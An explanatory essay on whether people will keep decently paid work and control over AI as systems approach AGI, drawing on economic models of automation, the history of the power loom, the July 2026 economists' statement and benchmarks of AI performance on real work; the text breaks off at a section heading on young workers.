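# Jobs and human control as AI approaches AGI: the arguments for optimism and their limits

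## What is being asked about jobs and control

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do many tasks that used to require trained people, such as writing software, drafting contracts and answering customers. Several companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do any work people can do. This prospect raises the questions of whether most people will still have decently paid work and whether people, individually and through their governments, will still be able to direct what AI systems and institutions do.

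Public debate often treats jobs and human control as a single issue. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a text for keeping humans in charge of AI, has endorsements from the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as from the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which worry mainly about losing control of powerful AI. Such alliances make sense, but people can have work without control, or control without work. A retired person in a democracy has no job but can still vote, while a serf had plenty of work and very little say. Showing that people will always find something useful to do therefore doesn't show that they will stay in charge, and a reliable off switch for AI doesn't help a paralegal whose firm no longer needs her.

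Anyone making a hopeful argument about AI should therefore state which outcome the argument supports and how capable AI can become before the argument fails. Doing so requires some definitions.

### AGI in a narrower and a wider sense

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) credits Mark Gubrud with first using the term "artificial general intelligence", in 1997, for systems that could replace human intelligence in nearly any operation that needs it. Writers have since used the term for at least two different things.

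In the narrower sense, AGI is about cognitive ability. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind list ten cognitive faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults on each. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores ten abilities at 10% each, and on that scale OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 27% and its 2025 model GPT-5 reached 57%. The scale deliberately excludes motor skills and touch, so a system could reach 100% and still be unable to change a bed. The paper also warns that the score does not directly predict automation.

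The wider sense covers all economically valuable work. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) says AGI exists once a finite amount of compute (the computing capacity used to train and run AI) is enough to replicate every type of work people do. He includes physical work, assuming that computers can control the necessary machines, and therapy and nursing, assuming that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. Work that AI can do may still be too expensive to automate. If replacing one masseur took a whole data center, the masseur would keep the job. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

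In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that the wide definition can ever hold completely. They argue that no amount of compute can replace an athlete, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. But they point out that the economy could grow without limit under a weaker condition, that AI can do enough of the tasks to keep output rising.

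OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because of the word "most", a system could meet this definition and still not outperform humans in a great many jobs.

For the jobs question, it is more useful to define AGI broadly, as AI that can do all, or nearly all, of the economically valuable work people can do. Many forecasts, though, concern something narrower. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this seems to exclude physical tasks such as walking. A forecast of AGI in that sense is therefore much more informative about a translator's job prospects than a plumber's.

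### Employment, unemployment, wages and the labor share

"Decently paid work for most people" also needs unpacking, because four common measures of it can move in different directions.

Employment is the number of people with jobs, often expressed as a share of the adult population. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force without a job, and the labor force includes only people who have work or are looking for it. The rate therefore leaves out people who have given up looking, so it can understate job losses. In October 2026, the United States had 163.6 million people in work and 7.1 million unemployed, which gave an unemployment rate of 4.1% and an employment-population ratio of 59.3% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). If AI put ten million of those workers out of a job and all of them stopped looking, the unemployment rate would rise only to 4.4%, while the employment-population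 ratio would fall to 55.7%.

Something similar happened on a far smaller scale a month later. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0% because the labor force shrank by about 178,000. The economist Carl Weinberg called the jobs report "awesomely strong," arguing that most people who want a job already have one, while others were alarmed. The figures do not show why people left the labor force, so they are not evidence either way about AI's effect on jobs.

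The value of a wage depends on how much it buys. In the same report, hourly wages were up 3% on the year while prices were up 3.7%, so an average hour of work bought slightly less than it had a year before, even though unemployment was low.

The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and data centers. The labor share can fall even when every worker gets a raise. In an economy of 100 workers who earn $50,000 each, wages total $5 million. If national income is $8 million, the labor share is 62.5%. If AI then raises national income to $15 million and each worker's pay to $60,000, workers earn 20% more, but wages total $6 million and the labor share falls to 40%. The owners' income triples, from $3 million to $9 million.

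Restrepo's model extends this pattern to the case where AI can do all the work that growth depends on. A worker can then earn at most what it would cost to replace her with compute. That cost is above zero, so wages do not vanish, and Restrepo finds that on average they end up higher than before AGI. But the supply of compute keeps growing and the supply of human skill does not, so labor's share of income tends toward zero. Thompson and colleagues consider the gain to workers much less certain. They note that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers start from partial automation and could lose as the remaining work is automated. Whether workers gain therefore depends on whether one measures wages or labor's share of income, and on the level of automation used as the starting point.

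### Meaningful human control

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, to ask how much of a decision a person must make before a weapon attacks. In its broader use, people have meaningful control when they can understand, direct, correct and stop what AI systems and AI-run institutions do, and when their decisions change the outcome. A loan officer who clicks "approve" on 300 machine recommendations an hour is part of the process but doesn't meet the last condition, because the loan decisions would be the same without her.

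The most familiar level of control is control over an AI system. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy supplies. The staff have control if they can find out why the agent placed an order, cancel the order, change the agent's instructions and shut it down. Their control depends partly on alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, and partly on whether anyone is monitoring the agent.

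Control over institutions is about who can make firms and governments change course. Voters can remove a government, courts can overrule an agency, and regulators can stop a firm. Obedient AI does not guarantee any of this, because a system that does exactly what its owner wants gives control to the owner, who may be a dictator. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* commits the company both to keeping powerful systems under human control and to preventing the concentration of power in a few companies, governments or individuals. Both commitments are needed because a company could keep all its systems obedient and still end up with concentrated power.

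Control can also mean control over one's own life, which includes choosing an occupation, turning down an offer, contesting a decision, and making plans that don't depend on somebody else's goodwill. A claimant who cannot find out why a computer cut her benefits has lost some of this control, even if the software works as intended and the government that runs it faces free elections. Income matters a great deal to this kind of control, which is one reason people keep confusing the jobs question with the control question.

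### How work and control can combine

Suppose people keep both their jobs and control over AI, so that life is more or less as it is now, with better tools. An accountant's software does the bookkeeping, and she spends her day advising clients. Her government can inspect the software and order changes to it, and voters can punish ministers who handle this badly.

People could also lose work and keep control. In such a country, most adults would have no job and would live on a payment that parliament funds by taxing data centers. Parties would campaign over the size of the payment. If the automated railway closed a line that the public wanted, ministers would reopen it. People might not be content without work, but they would still govern themselves.

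In the opposite case, people keep their jobs but lose control. This is easy to overlook because everyone would have a well-paid job and the employment statistics would look healthy. But a warehouse worker would take every instruction from a scheduling system that no manager could explain or overrule, and legislators would pass budgets that AI systems wrote and no member could check. Neither her boss nor her representative could change something she objected to.

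Finally, people could lose both their jobs and control. They would live on a monthly payment from the handful of companies that own the machines. They could not strike, because they would not work, and the state would need neither their taxes nor their service as soldiers. If the payment shrank, they would have no one to appeal to. Some researchers fear this outcome could come about through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them step by step, without any sudden takeover.

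So the two outcomes are distinct, but losing one may make the other harder to keep. Thompson and colleagues say that inequality between workers and the owners of AI could give the shareholders of AGI firms "overwhelming political power." Restrepo's model assumes that pay reflects what workers contribute, but that might then no longer be true, and people might come to need transfers that they lacked the power to demand.

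### The alarmed, the patient and the excited

Most of the economic argument is about jobs. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts it into three loose camps.

The alarmed believe that AI will replace a large portion of white-collar labor over roughly the next decade. For them to be right, AI must become able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions, employers must adopt it quickly and lay people off, and new jobs must not make up for the losses. Tawil places Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in this camp. Amodei has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, though he later described automation more as a productivity multiplier than as a job killer, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn*. The economist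 Anton Korinek and the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo are in this camp too. The scenario does not require AGI in the wide sense. Tawil thinks construction workers, food service workers, therapists and judges are likely to be safe for the immediate future.

The patient optimists expect AI to displace and assist workers gradually, over several decades or longer. They point to limits on what AI can do, how reliably it does it, and how fast organisations can reorganise around it. This group includes the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu of MIT. Their optimism is about timing, since most of them deny that demand for human labor will collapse in the next ten to fifteen years but leave open that AI could eventually transform work.

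The excited think AI will create more work than it destroys. It could do so by raising demand for tasks only people can do, by leaving consumers and firms with more money to spend elsewhere, and by making new kinds of business possible. Tawil divides this group into market optimists and conditional optimists. Market optimists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, expect the new jobs to come without policy changes. Conditional optimists, such as the economists David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson, think the new jobs are possible but depend on how societies develop and use AI. Autor calls his hopeful scenario "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible".

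Two disputes divide the camps. One is about the pace of AI progress and the barriers to adoption, and it mainly divides the alarmed from the patient. Each side can cite a test. In March 2026, expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 as good as or better than that of human professionals on 83% of a set of tasks from GDPval, a benchmark whose tasks take people seven hours on average. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that take people several days, the best system as of that month completed about 4% of the projects to a human standard. Newer models have come out since, so both figures are out of date, but the gap between them shows how much an estimate of AI's usefulness can depend on how long and messy the tested work is.

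The other dispute, between the alarmed and the excited, is over how strong and how fast job creation will be. If AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that employment grows. But if demand hardly changes, employment may fall, as when a shop replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant. The excited expect people to spend the savings on services with a human side, such as hospitality, personal training or crafts. The alarmed reply that firms may invest the gains in more automation, and that a laid-off analyst may be unable to become a nurse.

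The camps are partly compatible, and Tawil notes that each could be right in turn. Slow adoption might prove the patient camp right for some years, until a breakthrough removed the obstacles and brought about what the alarmed camp fears or what the excited camp hopes for. A breakthrough could also undermine the case made by many conditional optimists. They expect jobs to survive because each contains a long tail of tasks that AI does badly, and that reason weakens as AI improves. Market optimists go further and expect job creation to keep up even with highly capable AI.

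Economists disagree about how AI will affect the number of jobs. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists in early summer 2026, eight expected AI to cause no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net growth, according to *We Must Act Now* (2026), a piece from the newsletter Platformer reposted by beSpacific.

### The "We Must Act Now" statement

In July 2026, members of all three camps nevertheless signed the same text. Brynjolfsson and Korinek organised it with Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Tom Cunningham of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. It appeared on July 13 with more than 200 signatures, including 16 from Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later it had nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

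The statement's signatories write that AI may become "radically more powerful" over the next ten years. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. The risks include large-scale job displacement, and the opportunities include major gains in living standards. They say economists, policymakers and technology leaders must therefore act now to understand the economics and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI toward complementing people.

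The signatories include Acemoglu, Raimondo, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, Paul Krugman on the left, and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun also signed, as did OpenAI's chief financial officer Sarah Friar, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Silicon Canals stresses that the staff of AI companies signed as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything. Hassabis, himself a Nobel laureate, is not on the list.

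The organisers got this breadth by keeping the text short and vague. It contains no employment forecast and no particular policy, so it is evidence that many experts take the possibility seriously, but not that they agree on what will happen. Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that the signatories want policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Acemoglu answered that AI development already has a direction. He called the industry's pursuit of AGI "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work" and argued that the direction must change if AI is to complement people.

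Steering of this kind requires control over institutions. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes a separate comment from Bengio, who asked for "collective, democratic choices" instead of leaving the outcome to market forces. If voters and governments lost the ability to enforce such choices, the signatories' remedy for the jobs problem would no longer be available.

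## How automation raises or lowers the demand for human work

People were arguing about whether machines threaten jobs long before AI. In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. By 1821 he had changed his mind, and he wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work people did, "there would be no demand for labor." Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think the misery of England's handloom weavers probably influenced him. Economists now tend to study the question task by task. Whether automation raises or lowers the demand for labor depends mainly on how much money the machines save and what work they leave for people.

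### The task model

The task model divides production into separate tasks, whereas older models assumed that new technology makes workers or machines more productive at everything they do. Joseph Zeira built an early version in 1998, in which firms choose between labor and machines for each step of production. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used tasks to explain how computers replace people in routine work that follows explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, and help them with work that doesn't, such as managing a team. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo added the creation of new tasks to the model.

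Making and selling a shirt involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving and dyeing the cloth, keeping the accounts and shipping the result. Machines can do some of these tasks but not others, and when either a person or a machine could do a task, the firm uses whichever is cheaper. If a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes ten invoices in that time, each invoice costs $3 in labor. Software that can do the job will replace her only if it costs less than $3 per invoice.

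Automation can both lower and raise the demand for labor. Machines take tasks away from people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. They also lower costs, so the economy produces more and needs more labor for the remaining tasks, which is the productivity effect. Workers' total pay equals output times the labor share. In the simplest version of the model, where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, the labor share is the share of tasks that people do. Suppose output is $100 million and people do 60% of the tasks, so their total pay is $60 million. If automation then reduces their share of tasks to 50%, output has to grow by more than 20% for total pay to rise.

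Whether output grows that much depends on how much money the machines save. Software that processes an invoice for $2.90 displaces the clerk just as software that does it for ten cents would, but it saves almost nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that "so-so" technologies threaten workers more than brilliant ones do. Their example is automated customer service, which has replaced human staff but is widely thought to be poor.

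New tasks can have the opposite effect. In the nineteenth century, they created jobs for machinists, conductors and managers, and computers created jobs in database design and app development. When people are better suited to the new tasks than machines are, the labor share rises, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. If new tasks brought the labor share in the example back up to 55%, output would have to grow by only about 9% for total pay to rise.

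### When cheaper products save jobs

Within a single industry, automation's effect on employment depends largely on how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose translators in a city produce 1,000 pages a week, and each page takes an hour and costs $40. New software halves the labor and cost per page, and competition forces the translators to pass on the whole saving, so the price falls to $20. The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly sales respond to price. If it is *e*, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^*e*. Each page now takes half as much work, so employment becomes 0.5 × 2^*e* times its old level.

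| Price elasticity | Pages sold | Hours of work | Employment compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 707 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | unchanged |
| 2 | 4,000 | 2,000 | doubled |

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the general rule that when output per worker rises by 1%, employment in the industry changes by roughly *e* − 1 percent, where *e* is the price elasticity of demand. Employment therefore grows if *e* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The rule requires prices to fall along with costs. A firm without competitors could keep the saving, and then sales would not grow. The rule also requires each page to need some human work. If the software can translate without help, the human work per page falls to zero, and no growth in demand brings the jobs back.

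If demand for translation is inelastic, customers spend less on it in total when automation lowers its price. The money they save can create jobs in other industries, though perhaps not for the translators.

### Two histories of the power loom

American cotton mills adopted the power loom in 1814. Over the nineteenth century, output per worker in the industry rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. By that arithmetic, the industry needed about three times as much labor at the end of the century as at the start.

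The growth did not last. Bessen estimates that the price elasticity of demand for cotton cloth was about 2.1 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. The software in the translation example would more than double employment at the 1810 elasticity and cut it almost in half at the 1995 one. He finds the same decline in steel and cars, though he calls all these estimates very rough. His explanation is that when cloth is expensive, most people have many unmet uses for it, so a lower price increases sales a lot. Once they have enough clothes and curtains, a further price cut hardly increases sales. By 2011, the mills that made broadwoven cotton and synthetic fabrics employed 16,000 production workers, down from over 300,000 in 1958.

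The same machine was much worse for British handloom weavers, although automation had first made their trade prosperous. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795, and the cheaper yarn increased demand for weavers. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, the number of handloom weavers grew from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806, when they earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers. Their pay then fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, a loss of more than half in real terms.

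Yet the number of weavers kept rising, to 240,000 in 1820, and was still at least 200,000 in the early 1830s. Someone who looked only at employment would have missed the fall in pay. The weavers had few other jobs to go to, because Lancashire had no other booming industry and the power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820. Some also disliked factory discipline. The power loom probably doesn't explain all of the early fall in pay, since Britain had only about 14,000 of them in 1820. Weaving was easy to learn, and the influx of newcomers probably pushed pay down too. But power looms then multiplied to at least 100,000 by 1833, and a weaver's weekly pay had fallen to 75 pence by 1830.

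Demand for cloth also grew rapidly in Britain, and cotton exports rose more than twentyfold in thirty years. The weavers did not benefit because the machine did their task, and customers did not care whether cloth was woven by hand. Acemoglu and Johnson also stress that the weavers lacked power. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively.

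### Have new jobs always appeared?

A common argument for optimism is that people have worried about machines for two centuries and new jobs have always appeared, so they will appear again. The premise that new kinds of work have kept appearing has good support. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) linked eight decades of new job titles to US census records and estimated that about 60% of Americans working in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

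However, new tasks can take decades to spread. In Britain, they became widespread only after about 1850, when a weaver who had started work when the trade was thriving was old or dead. New tasks may also fail to keep pace with automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced US labor demand by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. They infer these effects from changes in each industry's labor share that wages and capital costs can't explain, so some of the apparent displacement could have another cause, such as growing market power. Still, the estimates give little reason to expect that new tasks will always offset displacement as they nearly did in the postwar decades.

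The bigger problem is that all these examples come from partial automation. Bessen found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. In every wave of automation so far, people moved into the many tasks that machines could not do.

The historical argument assumes that new tasks start out as tasks only people can do. AGI in the wide sense would make that assumption false. New tasks would still appear, and perhaps entirely new industries, but AI could do the work from the first day. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that what looks like a new task is usually a new combination of old ones. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the output and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots.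 If AI can do each component and combine them, the new combination doesn't create a job for a person. The historical argument is therefore much stronger for the next few years of uneven AI progress than for a world with AGI.

### Barely better and vastly better machines

In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, March 2026), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that if AI is going to take over a task, workers should hope it is enormously better at the task than they are, rather than mediocre.

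Suppose a home-care visit takes one hour of paperwork and one hour of care, each at a wage of $20, so it costs $40. A machine that does the paperwork for $19 cuts the price to $39. An hour's wage now buys only 2.6% more care. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, visits also increase by 2.6%, and since each visit needs half as much labor, almost half the jobs disappear. The machine's owners receive $19 of every $39 customers spend.

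Now suppose the machine does the paperwork for 20 cents. A visit then costs $20.20, an hour's wage buys nearly twice as much care, and the number of visits almost doubles. Nearly all the former paperwork staff can find work as carers, if they are willing and able to do it. Although the machine does half the tasks, it is so cheap that workers receive 99% of what customers spend. Most of the money goes to the bottleneck, the part of the service that nobody has managed to automate.

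Jones supports this with examples from farming and computing. In the eighteenth century, 80% to 90% of American workers were in agriculture. Less than 2% are today, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher. Most of the price of a bag of corn chips now covers transport, packaging and retail, and hardly any of it covers harvesting the corn. Computers are everywhere, but business investment in computer equipment and software peaked at around 4% of GDP.

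The early power loom fits the pessimistic half of Jones's argument well. According to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen 2016), the first commercially successful model, from 1803, made an effective 35 passes of the shuttle per minute, while a good handloom weaver made 65. It barely covered its costs, and did so partly because factories could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hire women at lower pay. By 1860 power looms reached 200 passes a minute, which made cloth cheap for everyone else but did not help the weavers. Jones's argument is about workers as a whole, and he accepts that rapid automation can hurt people who have no alternative work.

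Jones also limits the argument to uneven progress, in which AI becomes superb at some tasks and leaves others to people. He doubts that machines will do everything any time soon. If they did, human work would no longer be a bottleneck that attracts income, and he expects workers' share of income would become vanishingly small. Better AI therefore helps workers only up to a point, and AGI in the wide sense would be past that point.

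### Wages, the labor share and capital per worker

The home-care agency in the example can buy as much machine time as it wants at a fixed price. Across a whole economy, though, machines may be scarce, and then the effect of automation on wages depends on the amount of capital per worker.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from the fact that the average hourly wage equals the labor share times output per hour, so wages can rise while the labor share falls. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on the ratio of capital to labor. When capital is plentiful but can do few tasks, some of it goes to low-value uses, and automating more tasks raises wages. Once the labor share is below the wage-maximizing level, more automation lowers wages.

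Autor and Kausik use data from the United States and eleven other rich countries to estimate that the labor share is still above that level in all twelve. For the US, they estimate that a 1% fall in the labor share goes with a wage increase of about 2.4%, and that the falling labor share accounts for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

The theorem is more convincing than the estimates. The calculation uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, measured in dollars or euros, so measuring capital in thousands of dollars would change the result. The paper also warns that if the labor share falls because firms gain market power, wages should fall with it. In other models, too, a falling labor share doesn't guarantee higher wages. In a simulation in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), wages and the labor share both fall when capital per worker rises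 and new knowledge becomes more expensive to accumulate.

Demand for human work also depends on how closely AI can substitute for people. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, finds that AI raises wages unless AI capital and labor are much closer substitutes than standard estimates suggest. This is reassuring about AI that resembles earlier technology, but AGI is by definition a closer substitute for people than anything in the data behind those estimates.

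### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh model the path from partial automation to AGI, which they define as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. Their baseline model covers cognitive tasks, though they expect the need for compute to limit physical automation too.

They divide work into "atomistic" tasks, which are much smaller than the ones in a job description. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling a theory, preparing a slide and noticing that a student looks lost. They rank these tasks by complexity, the amount of compute a machine needs to do them. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain threshold, which rises exponentially as computing improves. If human tasks have no maximum complexity, some will always remain above the threshold, but if there is a maximum, machines will be able to do all of them once the threshold passes it.

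Wages can fall well before that day. In one model, the amount of capital is fixed, and one unit of capital can replace one worker in any automated task. The tasks are complements, so an abundance of one can't make up for a shortage of another. At first automation raises wages, because idle or badly used capital takes over some tasks and workers can concentrate on the rest. But as automation spreads, workers crowd into fewer tasks, and each extra worker there adds less. Eventually some workers do better competing with machines on automated tasks, and everyone's wage drops to what a unit of capital earns.

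That happens when the automated share of tasks reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labor. With ten units of capital per worker, this is about 91%. In a numerical example with that ratio, Korinek and Suh find that total wages climb until machines do about 83% of tasks and then fall by about 85%. When wages reach their lowest point, 9% of tasks still require people. To keep wages up, there must therefore be enough human-only tasks to keep labor scarce.

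Saving and investment can prevent the fall, because more capital per worker pushes back the point at which it begins. The outcome therefore depends on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation. Suppose human tasks have no maximum complexity, and machines take over a constant percentage *a* of the remaining tasks each year. Let *G* be the long-run growth rate of capital when automation is nearly complete, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In Korinek and Suh's illustration, *G* works out at 18% and σ is 0.5.

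| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | What happens to wages in the long run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to (1 − σ)*G*, here 9% | They grow at *a*/(1 − σ) | At 1%, wages grow by 2% a year |
| Between (1 − σ)*G* and *G*, here 9% to 18% | They grow at (*G* − *a*)/σ | At 12%, wages grow by 12% a year |
| Above *G*, here 18% | They fall to the return on capital and stay there | At 20%, wages stop growing |

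The case with 1% automation is what they call business as usual, and it resembles the past century in rich countries. Up to 9%, faster automation makes wages grow faster, and beyond that it slows them down. These particular percentages should not be taken as forecasts, since growth of 18% a year is about nine times what rich countries are used to. In the 12% example, wages rise forever but output grows at 18%, so labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. (The paper gives the limit as one in this case, but that contradicts its own growth rates.)

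If human tasks have a maximum complexity, no amount of saving protects wages. Once machines can do every task, an additional worker is worth as much as an additional unit of capital, and the wage falls to that level. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after 20 years and after five, the range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In both simulations, wages collapse before automation is complete, after about three years in the faster one. In another scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but a long tail of hard tasks remains. As capital slowly accumulates, labor becomes scarce again, and wages start to recover around year nine.

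Korinek and Suh point out that the human brain has finite computing capacity, which suggests a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can perform. If there is such a limit, wages can rise forever only if societies reserve some tasks for people, such as judging or lawmaking, or if AI progress stops short of human ability.

Wages can collapse relative to output without a collapse in living standards. In the basic model the return on capital is constant, so wages stagnate once they have fallen to it. If AI also speeds up technological progress, that return rises, and wages rise with it. Scarce natural resources have the opposite effect. When minerals or other fixed inputs receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Korinek and Suh did not combine the two effects in one model, so they can't tell which would be larger. In the model, a single household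 owns all the capital, so it would grow richer even as its wages collapsed. Someone who lives on wages alone would have no capital income to offset the loss.

Slowing automation is one way to keep labor scarce. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would let automation run freely for about 14 years and then hold it back. Wages would keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. At first the country would lose little output, but eventually it would give up almost all of the output it could have had, so pressure to abandon the policy would grow every year.

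## What has happened to jobs so far

In Korinek and Suh's models, wages depend on the share of tasks machines can do and how fast that share grows. Nobody has measured the share for a whole economy, but several groups have tested AI on samples of real work. Payroll records and household surveys now cover more than three years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over that time, AI's test results have improved very fast. Total employment has shown little effect, but employers have become slower to hire young people in the occupations most exposed to AI.

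### What AI can do at work

OpenAI based GDPval on the tasks that take up most of people's time in 44 of the occupations that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 test tasks and graded the results by comparing the AI's work on each task with a human professional's and choosing the better one or calling a tie. GPT 5.4's 83% in March 2026 is its share of wins and ties on 220 of these tasks, according to Tawil.

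The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, totaling over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. The projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork, and the median one took 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The AI receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human evaluators compare its work with the paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good.

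The length of the projects does not seem to explain why these tests gave 83% and about 4% in the same month. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that an AI's success rate on the index does not fall as the time a person needs rises. Models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

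The kind of work matters more. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The freelance projects end in 3D models, videos, audio tracks and floor plans, so the AI has to operate professional software, which is one of its weakest skills. A project also fails if any essential part fails. Suppose an advertisement needs a script, drawings, animation, sound and correct timing, and an AI gets each right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five will be right only 33% of the time.

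Neither test covers working out what needs doing, which is a difficult part of most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well-defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI can take over a whole profession.

By March, scores on GDPval had little room left to rise. Scores on the Remote Labor Index were still low, and the best one has since risen about tenfold.

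| Date | Best system | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November figure, which comes from Anthropic's comparison of its new model with others. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. Some of the earlier improvement came from a better set-up. In July, each system had up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticized its work and sent it back for revision.

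People still have to score the index. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety had calibrated on older models scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human judges scored it at 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model behind it was crude and had no textures.

Cost matters as well as quality. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, whereas the freelancers' projects were worth about $580 on average. At $150 per project, a success rate of 41.3% would lower the cost of each acceptable result to about $360, although someone would still have to pick out the failures.

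The research group Epoch AI has tested AI on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models scored 65% on average in October 2026. None of the newer models tested a month later met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). A model that meets two-thirds of the requirements can save a researcher a good deal of time, but someone still has to check which requirements it missed.

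Workers may get some warning as AI improves. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. AI mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of it suddenly mastering a narrow set. A single occupation is therefore less likely to lose its work suddenly, but many occupations could come under pressure together.

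### Young workers in exposed occupations

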